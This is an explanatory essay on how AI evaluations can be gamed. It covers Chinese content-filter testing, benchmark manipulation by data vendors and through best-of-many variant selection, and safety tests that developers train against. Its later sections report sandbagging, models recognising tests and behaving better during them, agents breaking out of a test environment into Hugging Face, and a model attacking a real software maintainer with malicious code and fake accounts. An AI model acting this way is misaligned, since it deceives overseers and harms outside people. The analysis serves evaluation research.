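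Filters on questions were very consistent, unlike those on answers. Filters blocked an answer to 349 questions at least once, but did so in all five attempts for only 29 of them. A service could therefore satisfy an official who asked a question once and still answer it the next day.

The rules account for such filters. The national standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's own output, before any other processing, and the Guangzhou guide's two kinds of test account let officials compare the chatbot with and without its added moderation. The standard also requires providers to check what users type. Unlike Volkswagen's defeat device, this kind of filter is known to officials and keeps running after the test. Users do get a more restricted service, although anyone who downloads the model's weights and runs them elsewhere avoids the filter.

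Large services seem to keep conforming after they open to the public. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests in which DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie all followed the government's official narratives, with some censorship happening as the answers appeared. But neither of these studies compared a chatbot's behaviour in use with its score on the official test, so there is no equivalent of the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen. Both studies also covered big companies with their own compliance staff, and no comparable evidence exists for the small firms most likely to have hired an agency.

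Outsiders seldom have a safety score to compare with. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch. The companies may well have tested the others privately. The rules can also hinder anyone who wants to probe a chatbot. TC260-003 told providers to suspend users who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day, and the 2025 standard keeps the requirement but lets providers choose the numbers.

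The state's later inspections suggest that approval doesn't guarantee lasting compliance. In December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published findings from that year's police inspections of registered models and services. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services lacked the required cybersecurity protections (Faisal (2026), in *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The ministry didn't say how many companies it inspected or how it chose them. The findings concern the procedures behind the chatbots, which officials assess largely from documents, and don't show that chatbots had started giving forbidden answers.

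One leading developer had not properly supervised the qualifications and training of the outside workers who labelled its data, according to InternetUA's *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту* (2026). The national standard requires companies to train and examine such workers. CSET had questioned in *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) how closely companies would follow the standards while rushing to develop new models.

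The police also warned that a company offering an AI app to the public needs its own filing and safety assessment, even if the underlying model has already been filed. That should bring the agencies more customers. But the police also said they may treat a security policy as evidence of mismanagement if the company can't prove it carried out the policy. If a client bought its policies from an agency and never acted on them, the police could use the documents that helped it through the filing as evidence against it.

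## Benchmark scores and the companies that sell data to raise them

A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI models. Developers advertise scores when they launch a model, and customers and investors look at them, though a model can go on sale without a high score. People who read the scores want to know how well a model will do the work they care about. A developer can raise a score by making the model better at that work or by training it on material made to resemble the benchmark. Data vendors sell material that may do either.

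### What the vendors supply

Data vendors used to pay large numbers of people to label pictures or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Many now sell exercises for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task and adjusts based on its grade. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese market, each exercise consists of a task, a simulated environment and a grader.

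In one example from the report, a boss writes that he wants to see someone in Shanghai next week and asks the model to arrange it. The vendor builds an imitation company with email, a calendar and a booking system. The model has to work out from old messages whom the boss means, check both people's calendars and book the trip. The software resets everything after each attempt so the model can try many times. A program can grade a simpler task, such as entering invoices, just by comparing the amounts. Grading the trip requires a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts, which can have more than a hundred items.

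Vendors also build copies of programs such as Salesforce and Excel for models to practise in. The Information reports that the smaller contracts run from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. In China, Huxiu's sources quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420) for one record of a real user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a full record of a complex task. A vendor can sell some data sets to several developers and spread the cost. But it can rarely sell the same developer more data of the same kind, because the developer can rework 100,000 purchased examples into 300,000 itself.

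Buyers find it hard to judge the quality of the data they buy. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026) retells the story of a 5 million yuan order for questions and answers about law, medicine and programming. The developer paid 50 yuan an item, but after several layers of subcontracting, the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan. Because buyers usually checked only 3% to 5% of a delivery, the contractors prepared the first 5% with care and filled in the rest with scripts. Developers now train small models with and without a vendor's data, compare the results and blacklist vendors whose data doesn't help. In the conference talk *State of Data*, Cai (2026) reports that labs use 20 to 30 vendors because they don't trust any one vendor to maintain quality as orders grow.

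A comparison of this kind has to measure the gain on some test, and if that test is a public benchmark, the vendor's best strategy is to supply whatever raises the score on it.

### A test that sells its own training data

Sean Cai, who builds private benchmarks, described a way for vendors to create demand for their data. A vendor hires experts and uses a chatbot to generate plausible tasks. The experts solve the tasks, and the vendor keeps those where a model's answer differs from theirs. It publishes these tasks as a difficult benchmark, then sells data that improves scores on it.

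Z Finance describes a Chinese version nicknamed "Olympiad coaching class", drawing partly on a blog by Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on this stage of training. A vendor announces that all the leading models except one partner's have failed its new test. This alarms executives and investors at the other developers, and the vendor can offer them a "sprint pack" prepared from the same source as the test. According to Su, low scores help vendors sell data. Some vendors allegedly lower scores by using graders that accept only one of several correct methods, leaving questions ambiguous, or joining unrelated tasks into one very long one.

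These statements come from insiders and journalists, none of whom names a vendor that did all of this. Cai helps companies make money from records of their real work, so he benefits if developers distrust manufactured tasks.

Public documents show that several companies both publish tests and sell training data. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) reproduces a page on which the vendor Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while also ranking their models on its own leaderboard, SEAL. According to Huxiu, the vendor Mercor says its research department covers the whole cycle from evaluation to data to training. Scale AI also helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the exam's organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed.

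Much less evidence supports the last step, in which a vendor sells data aimed at its own test. No public contract, invoice or price list shows such a sale.

Test makers also have an honest reason to select questions that models fail, since a test that every model passes can't rank them. But this puts the models used for the selection at a disadvantage against any newcomer. It also concentrates mistakes in the answer key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 90% of the sound ones. Of every 1,000 candidates, 95 sound questions and nearly all 50 faulty ones remain, so about a third of the finished test is faulty. Surge AI's *Benchmarks are broken* puts the share of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam at 30%. Surge sells expert-written data and has a commercial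 reason to criticise other people's tests, but the arithmetic makes such a figure believable.

A vendor's test can favour its customers without anyone intending it. Bansal and Maini had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stand in for the expert staff of two rival vendors. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models on about 800 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 51% of the time, and Claude did so 61% of the time. A developer that buys data from a vendor may therefore do better on that vendor's leaderboard because its model was trained on the kind of answers the graders prefer. Bansal and Maini don't see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings.

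### The best of 27 variants

Developers also raise scores without a vendor's help. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that started as an academic project, shows visitors anonymous answers from two models to a question of their choice and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model $i$ has a strength $\pi_i$ and beats model $j$ with probability

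$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena had let a few companies test many unnamed model variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own complaints about the Arena.

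Choosing the best of many scores produces a gain even if the variants are equally good. Each measured score equals the true one plus some luck, because only a limited number of people have voted. Write $\sigma$ for the standard error, the typical size of that luck. If it follows a normal distribution with density $\varphi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$, the highest of $N$ scores exceeds the true one on average by

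$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx.$$

For $N=27$ this comes to $2.0\,\sigma$. The size of $\sigma$ can be estimated from a test in which Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points.

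| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

A model with a 22-point advantage should win about 53% of its contests instead of 50%, a difference few users would notice. The advantage matters more on the leaderboard, where four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

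Real variants aren't identical, so choosing among them can gain more than this. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, each stronger on different benchmarks, scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from many differing variants, but the paper puts it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the size of the gain remains unclear. If the Arena kept collecting votes after launch and counted only the new ones, the part of the gain that comes from luck would disappear, but the developer would still have found the variant that Arena visitors like best.

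Llama 4's rank near the top of the Arena was due to more than luck. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and the company released a different one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

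Private variants also give developers data, because a developer that runs its own model sees every question visitors send to it. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the following month. To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions.

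| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on 57 academic subjects. Singh and colleagues conclude from the model's flat MMLU scores that the gain was specific to the Arena and didn't make the model better in general. That goes a little too far, because practice in answering visitors' questions might make a model more useful to people who ask such questions, even though it would hardly teach the model more law or chemistry. But GPT-4o judged the answers, so some of the gain may be in style.

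Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. In the calculation above, a limit of three would reduce the number of points a company can expect to gain by luck from 22 to 9.

### Repeated submissions and the Ladder

Every score a developer receives from a held-out test reveals something about the answers. *The Ladder*, a 2015 paper by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, studies this in machine-learning competitions where contestants submit answers repeatedly and see a score each time.

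Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random answers. Some of them score 51% or 52% by luck, others 48% or 49%. He reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, so that nearly all 400 sets are now slightly better than chance. Then he takes a majority vote among them on each question. With $k$ submissions and $n$ questions, the resulting set of answers scores about

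$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right),$$

which is 69% here. The contestant has not learned anything about the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, a leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a fixed margin, and it rounds the scores it shows. With a margin of five points, the first random set would probably appear as 50%, and there is only about a one-in-four chance that any of the other 399 would score above 55%. If none does, the contestant sees 50% every time and can't tell which sets to reverse.

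They proved a guarantee for contestants who plan each submission around the previous scores. With a suitable margin, the announced best score differs from the true one by an amount of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 attempts to 10,000 makes little difference. On a leaderboard that shows exact scores, the error from the random-answer trick grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the same increase makes the error ten times larger, provided it remains small.

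The Ladder hides real improvements smaller than the margin, which would annoy developers who compete over single points. It also depends on contestants never seeing the questions. It could limit the gain from Meta's 27 scores, but it would do nothing about the prompts Meta collected through the 27 variants.

### How many tasks a developer has to train on

Many benchmarks combine dozens of tests into one ranking, and a developer can choose which of them to train on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as election fraud. Each test is a voter who ranks the models, and training on a test is like bribing that voter to put the developer's model first. How hard it is to rig the ranking depends on how the benchmark combines the votes.

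Suppose a developer's model averages 70% on a benchmark of 57 subjects, and the leading model averages 80%. The developer's model is then 570 percentage points behind when the scores for all subjects are added up. If it scores 40% on ten subjects, and training on a subject raises its score there to 100%, training on those ten adds 600 points and puts it in first place.

Suppose the benchmark instead ranks models by mean win rate, the average share of other models that each one matches or beats. A perfect score in a subject then counts for no more than a narrow win. If the model's win rate is 0.5 in every subject and the leader's average is 0.9, each subject the developer trains on adds 0.5 to the model's total and takes 1/22 from the leader's. The developer has to train on about 42 subjects to overtake the leader.

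Gordienko and colleagues did this calculation for every model on two real leaderboards. The table shows how many tasks a typical model would have to train on to come first.

| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
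| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation favors the developer by assuming that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never lowers scores on other tasks. The typical model is further from first place than the models whose developers are most tempted to cheat. On MMLU, about one model in seven could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when models are ranked by average score, compared with one in 22 when they are ranked by mean win rate.

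They also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard in general. This offers little protection, because ordinary software can solve the problem for benchmarks of realistic size. The number of tasks matters more, since training on 45 subjects costs more than training on 16 and is easier to detect. Mean win rate also has the drawback that two models can swap places when somebody adds or removes a third. This was one reason Stanford's HELM project, which ran the MMLU tests, switched to average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025.

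### Questions that models have already seen

Test questions can contaminate a model's training data by accident, because developers train models on much of the internet and most older benchmarks are there. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Wohnig and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 filled in a hidden MMLU answer option 57% of the time, far more often than it could have by guessing.

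Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on what developers tell them. This was the case with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024 OpenAI advertised its o3 model partly on its FrontierMath result. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, that both organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI announced o3, and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

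Branford and Kraft treat the affair as a case of gaming, but the public evidence supports a narrower criticism. Readers in December 2024 didn't know they had a reason to ask whether OpenAI had trained on the problems. Nobody has shown that it did, and Epoch AI has said that it kept some of the problems from the company.

OpenAI later abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to establish, and announced in February 2026 that it had lost its value. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and the project's own tests check it. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the benchmark's loss of value in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026): models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. According to Huxiu, OpenAI examined 138 tasks and found substantial faults in 59.4% of them.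 OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark was probably lower, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the 500.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only solutions that closely follow the original programmer's, a model that has seen the original has an advantage over one that solves the problem in its own way. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may then mean that a model remembers more of the original solutions.

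### Scores and real work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch AI calculates from benchmark scores.

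This is one organisation's work, graded by its own staff. The difference also doesn't have to come from gaming, because benchmarks may leave out some of what the work requires. The models Epoch AI tested tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to identify the main finding, and a test with short, checkable answers would not reveal either fault.

Surge AI's recent coding test includes an example of such an omission. In one task, a user asks the model to change a payment system so that when it fails to process a partner company's message, it logs the whole message and reports success, so that the partner stops resending it. GPT-6 Astra made the change as asked. An experienced engineer would have objected, because payments could go missing and customers' account details would sit unprotected in the log. According to TMTPost's *“跑高分”不等于“能交付”* (2026), four leading models scored between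 80% and 82% for code that worked. Two Claude models scored about 75%, and two GPT models a little over 50%, on whether they questioned a request as a good colleague would.

TMTPost also notes that it suits Surge's business very well to conclude that only long tasks written by well-paid experts can distinguish between models. Epoch AI, which doesn't depend on selling such tasks, also found a large difference between models with similar benchmark scores. That makes Surge's result easier to believe, though the two tests measured different things.

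Even a good overall score can leave out what a buyer needs to know. Cai found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored within three points of each other on a private finance test, but GPT was better at the arithmetic and Opus at the method.

### Whether targeted training teaches anything

A developer can reply that benchmark-targeted training often teaches the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that practises on thousands of imitation spreadsheets may get better at spreadsheets, just as cram-school pupils may get better at mathematics. Truong and colleagues frame this as a question of strategic classification, asking whether the benchmark leads developers to game it or to improve their models.

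Whether a higher score reflects real improvement depends largely on how close the training material is to the test. Copies of test questions teach a model mainly the answers, while varied tasks of the same kind may teach it the skill. Evaluators can check by giving the model new tasks, preferably from a different author who uses different software and different graders. If the gain persists, most of it was improvement. Few vendors or developers publish such a comparison. Cai objects to manufactured tasks partly because they are too short to show whether a model has improved. In a long piece of work, each decision changes the next one, so success on isolated questions is weak evidence of success on the whole.

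Moritz Hardt, who helped found the study of strategic classification and designed the Ladder, has since written a book about benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In the book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt accepts that benchmarks invite gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do, especially in comparisons with people. He also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have locked the test questions away, but researchers put them on the internet, competed over them for decades and still made enormous progress.

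A benchmark can rank models correctly even when every score is too high. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of the ImageNet image-recognition test by repeating the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, but their ranking hardly changed. All the developers had used the original test for years, so it had inflated their scores about equally.

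This fails when some developers prepare for a test more than others. Hardt and two colleagues, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner, proposed giving every model the same additional training on the relevant kind of task before the test, rather than trying to prevent coaching. When they did, the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones built with the same amount of computing largely vanished. That advantage had come mostly from better preparation. As in the running example, once everyone can add the same 30 points, the order again follows quality. The method requires access to a model's weights or a service for retraining it, and the developers of the strongest models may not offer either to an outside tester.

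### Private questions and public design

Another response is to hide the questions, as Scale AI's SEAL does, which makes memorising the test much harder. But readers then have to take the owner's word that the questions are good and the grading is fair, and the owner may sell data to the companies it ranks.

Truong and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the test's owner keeps the content (questions, answers and scoring thresholds) private but publishes the design: what the test is meant to measure, how the scoring works in general, and evidence that scores correlate with the target quality. The SAT works roughly like this, as does the face-recognition test run by NIST, the US standards agency. NIST publishes its procedures and detailed results but keeps its images secret even after a test is over.

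An AI benchmark is harder to keep secret than an exam. Kaplan needed 22 people to recover most of a pool of GRE questions, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question word for word the first time anyone runs the benchmark. The developer doesn't receive the answers, but it can pay experts to write them. The tester must either rely on the developer's promise not to keep the questions or persuade the developer to hand over the model, so that the tester can run it on a computer the developer can't monitor.

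Wohnig and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by replacing a fixed share of the questions in every round. The owner would publish the retired questions so that outsiders could check them. Before the test, it would also publish a digital fingerprint of each question. Outsiders couldn't reconstruct a question from its fingerprint, but they could later use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the question. The plan also needs people to keep writing good questions. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that raising scores is expensive but follows a fairly clear method, while there is no comparable method for creating meaningful tests of the strongest models.

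How much effort should go into keeping a benchmark secret depends on how people use the score. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes using a benchmark to guide research from using it to certify that a system is ready. A researcher comparing two training methods can still use a public test that inflates both scores. But a hospital choosing software, or a regulator, needs to know how a particular system will behave, and an inflated score could seriously mislead either of them.

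Developers' attempts still need to be limited when a test's questions are private, perhaps even more than when they are public. Private tests tend to be small because expert-written tasks are expensive. Surge's coding test has 60 tasks, so the score of a model that can solve 40% of tasks like these has a standard error of about six points. If a developer could privately test 27 equally good variants of that model on a secret test of that size and publish the best result, the published score would average about 53%, even if no variant had seen any of the questions.

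## Safety evaluations when developers train against them

Developers want high scores on safety evaluations that test behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help build a weapon or is honest about its own mistakes, but low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, because a high score can oblige them to take expensive precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's training, tests and safeguards, reports one such case. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company encrypted its stored copies of the model, monitored all its use of tools and at first limited its use inside the company.

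A developer can game a test of behaviour by making the model look better than it is, but gaming a test of dangerous capabilities means making it look weaker. The developer could train the model to refuse the test's questions while leaving its knowledge intact for anyone who gets past the refusals. Testers guard against this by switching off filters, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did when it tested Astra's behaviour in hacking exercises. A model can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When Meta's Muse Spark model was told to sandbag, its scores on the targeted capability tests fell by 32 percentage points while its general knowledge score changed by only 0.4, according to Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks*. An evaluator who checked only for a general loss of ability would have missed this drop. The experiment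 doesn't show that Muse Spark would sandbag without being told to.

Contamination also biases the two kinds of test in opposite directions. A model trained on leaked hacking exercises looks more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, while one trained on leaked questions from a refusal test looks safer than it is.

There are at least three ways a model's score on a test of behaviour can improve without the model becoming safer. The developer can train the model on material close to the test, or try many versions and release the one that scores best. The model may also come to recognise tests and behave better in them than in use, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory emissions tests and polluted less during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code for this deliberately, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests as a side effect of training that its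 developer meant to make it safer.

### Training on material close to the test

OpenAI used attacks written by other models to train and test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. To check that Astra had learned more than how to resist its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model it had kept out of training. It also ran longer tests in which the attacker adapts to Astra's answers, and it describes those attackers as held out and quite different from the ones in training. These are proper held-out tests, but the same company built the attackers for both training and testing, so they may share weaknesses.

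The evidence on prompt injection is less independent. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page or document and meant to take control of a model reading it. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker, following an approach it calls GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red to produce its internal evaluations. The share of hidden instructions that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Some of this gain may be specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. OpenAI also worked with the security company Gray Swan on outside tests, which are better evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

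Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the section on alignment, which concerns whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. The revision clarified which alignment tests OpenAI had built after training. It also explained how a honeypot test, which offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave, related to training and to an incident that July. In that incident, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

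Without these disclosures, a reader can't tell whether a result comes from a held-out test or one the developer trained against. A test built after training can't have leaked into that training, but a developer that knows which failures it trained against may still write a new test that resembles the old ones.

As with benchmarks, choosing prompts that earlier models failed favours newer models, even if nobody trains on those prompts. OpenAI built one set of benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and generated its fixed jailbreak prompts by attacking earlier GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 10% of requests, and their failures are independent. If the developer collects 1,000 requests that the old model mishandled and tests both models on them, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is safer. Real models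 share many weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller. OpenAI warns that the scores don't represent ordinary traffic, and says it expected earlier models to score lower on the jailbreak prompts. A fairer comparison would use requests chosen without regard to how either model handled them.

### Choosing the version that passes

OpenAI has introduced alignment evaluations that a version of Astra must pass before the company makes it widely available to its own staff. This requirement should stop some bad versions, but it also gives the company a reason to adjust a version that fails and try again, which creates the same problem as Meta's testing of 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena.

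Suppose a model passes if it fails on at most six of 300 prompts, or 2%, and every version of the model has a true failure rate of 4%. A single version has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 such versions and their luck is independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one passes. The developer could then publish a failure rate of 2% or less for a model that actually fails 4% of the time. If the developer tested the chosen version on 300 new prompts, its chance of passing would again be about 4%. Readers could not correct for this if the system card gave only the final version's score and not the number of versions tried.

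Developers can also select for test recognition without intending to. If some versions of a model behave well everywhere and others only when they recognise a test, both kinds will pass an alignment evaluation that both can recognise.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions. These include secretly breaking a rule and withholding information that matters to the task. The researchers taught the models written principles against such actions, had them reason about the principles before acting, and tested them in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

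After the training, o3 also wrote more often that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. If the two sets of figures cover the same tests and only stated awareness matters, that rise could explain at most 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. But a model may recognise a test without saying so. The researchers found that the more aware o3 was of being tested, the fewer covert actions it took, so they couldn't rule out that recognising tests had caused part of the improvement.

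Anthropic could examine the inside of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same year. Its researchers found that some features, patterns of activity that correspond to concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", had grown stronger during training. Longterm Wiki reports that suppressing these features reduced how often the model mentioned a test from 80% of the time to between 0% and 40%, and raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The perfect score had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though the model still behaved well more than 90% of the time with the features suppressed. Suppressing features may also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to tests.

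Critics blamed Anthropic's alignment training, arguing that scenarios like those in the tests had taught the model to spot them. A pre-release version of the later Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned tests unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it could still tell tests from real use. Counting how often models mention tests therefore gives only a lower limit on how often they recognise them. OpenAI has a similar problem with Astra, which is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

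Meta compared public and internal tests in its April 2026 safety report on Muse Spark. In 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from Meta's own evaluations, the model wrote that it was probably being tested. Kili Technology attributes the difference largely to the model not having seen the data in the internal tests. That is plausible, but Meta's tests may also have been more realistic, or may have covered subjects where tests are harder to spot. Kili sells custom evaluations, so it benefits from the conclusion that companies need private tests. Meta's report also quotes Apollo Research as saying that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

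Earlier research suggests that more capable models will generally be better at recognizing tests. Needham and others asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Multiple-choice options, tools for submitting answers and unusually tidy requests all gave tests away. Chaudhary and others found that evaluation awareness rose predictably with size across 15 models with public weights.

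In 2026, Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found large differences between developers. It used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives these scores for evaluation awareness.

| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
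| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The article describes a high score as a sign that a model recognised the test and adjusted to it. It also reports that DeepSeek's model recognised that the scenario was fictional but didn't consistently act on that, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning. A low score is therefore not evidence of a more honest model, and a high score doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had believed the scenario was real.

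Neo's results don't directly support The Next Web's further claim that evaluation awareness undermines China's content test. A model can easily recognise a dramatic scenario about its own survival as a test, but an official who asks about Tiananmen Square types much the same question as an ordinary user. Recognition is a more serious problem when evaluators have to construct an elaborate situation, such as when they test whether a model will misbehave during long tasks.

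### Replaying a real attack

In July 2026 an AISI evaluation gave evaluators a rare case of serious misbehaviour towards real people. AISI had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with live internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

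AISI's researchers then replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes. They started from the model's own summary of its earlier work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

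When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation separately, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they gave the same answer. A safety test made up of questions about right and wrong would therefore have overstated how well all six behaved. Training mainly on such questions may improve a model's answers more than its conduct, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not test that explanation because they lacked the necessary information about Anthropic's training.

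They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, the model had to complete a hacking exercise and could attack an outsider to make progress. Opus and Mythos are Anthropic's models, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
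| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

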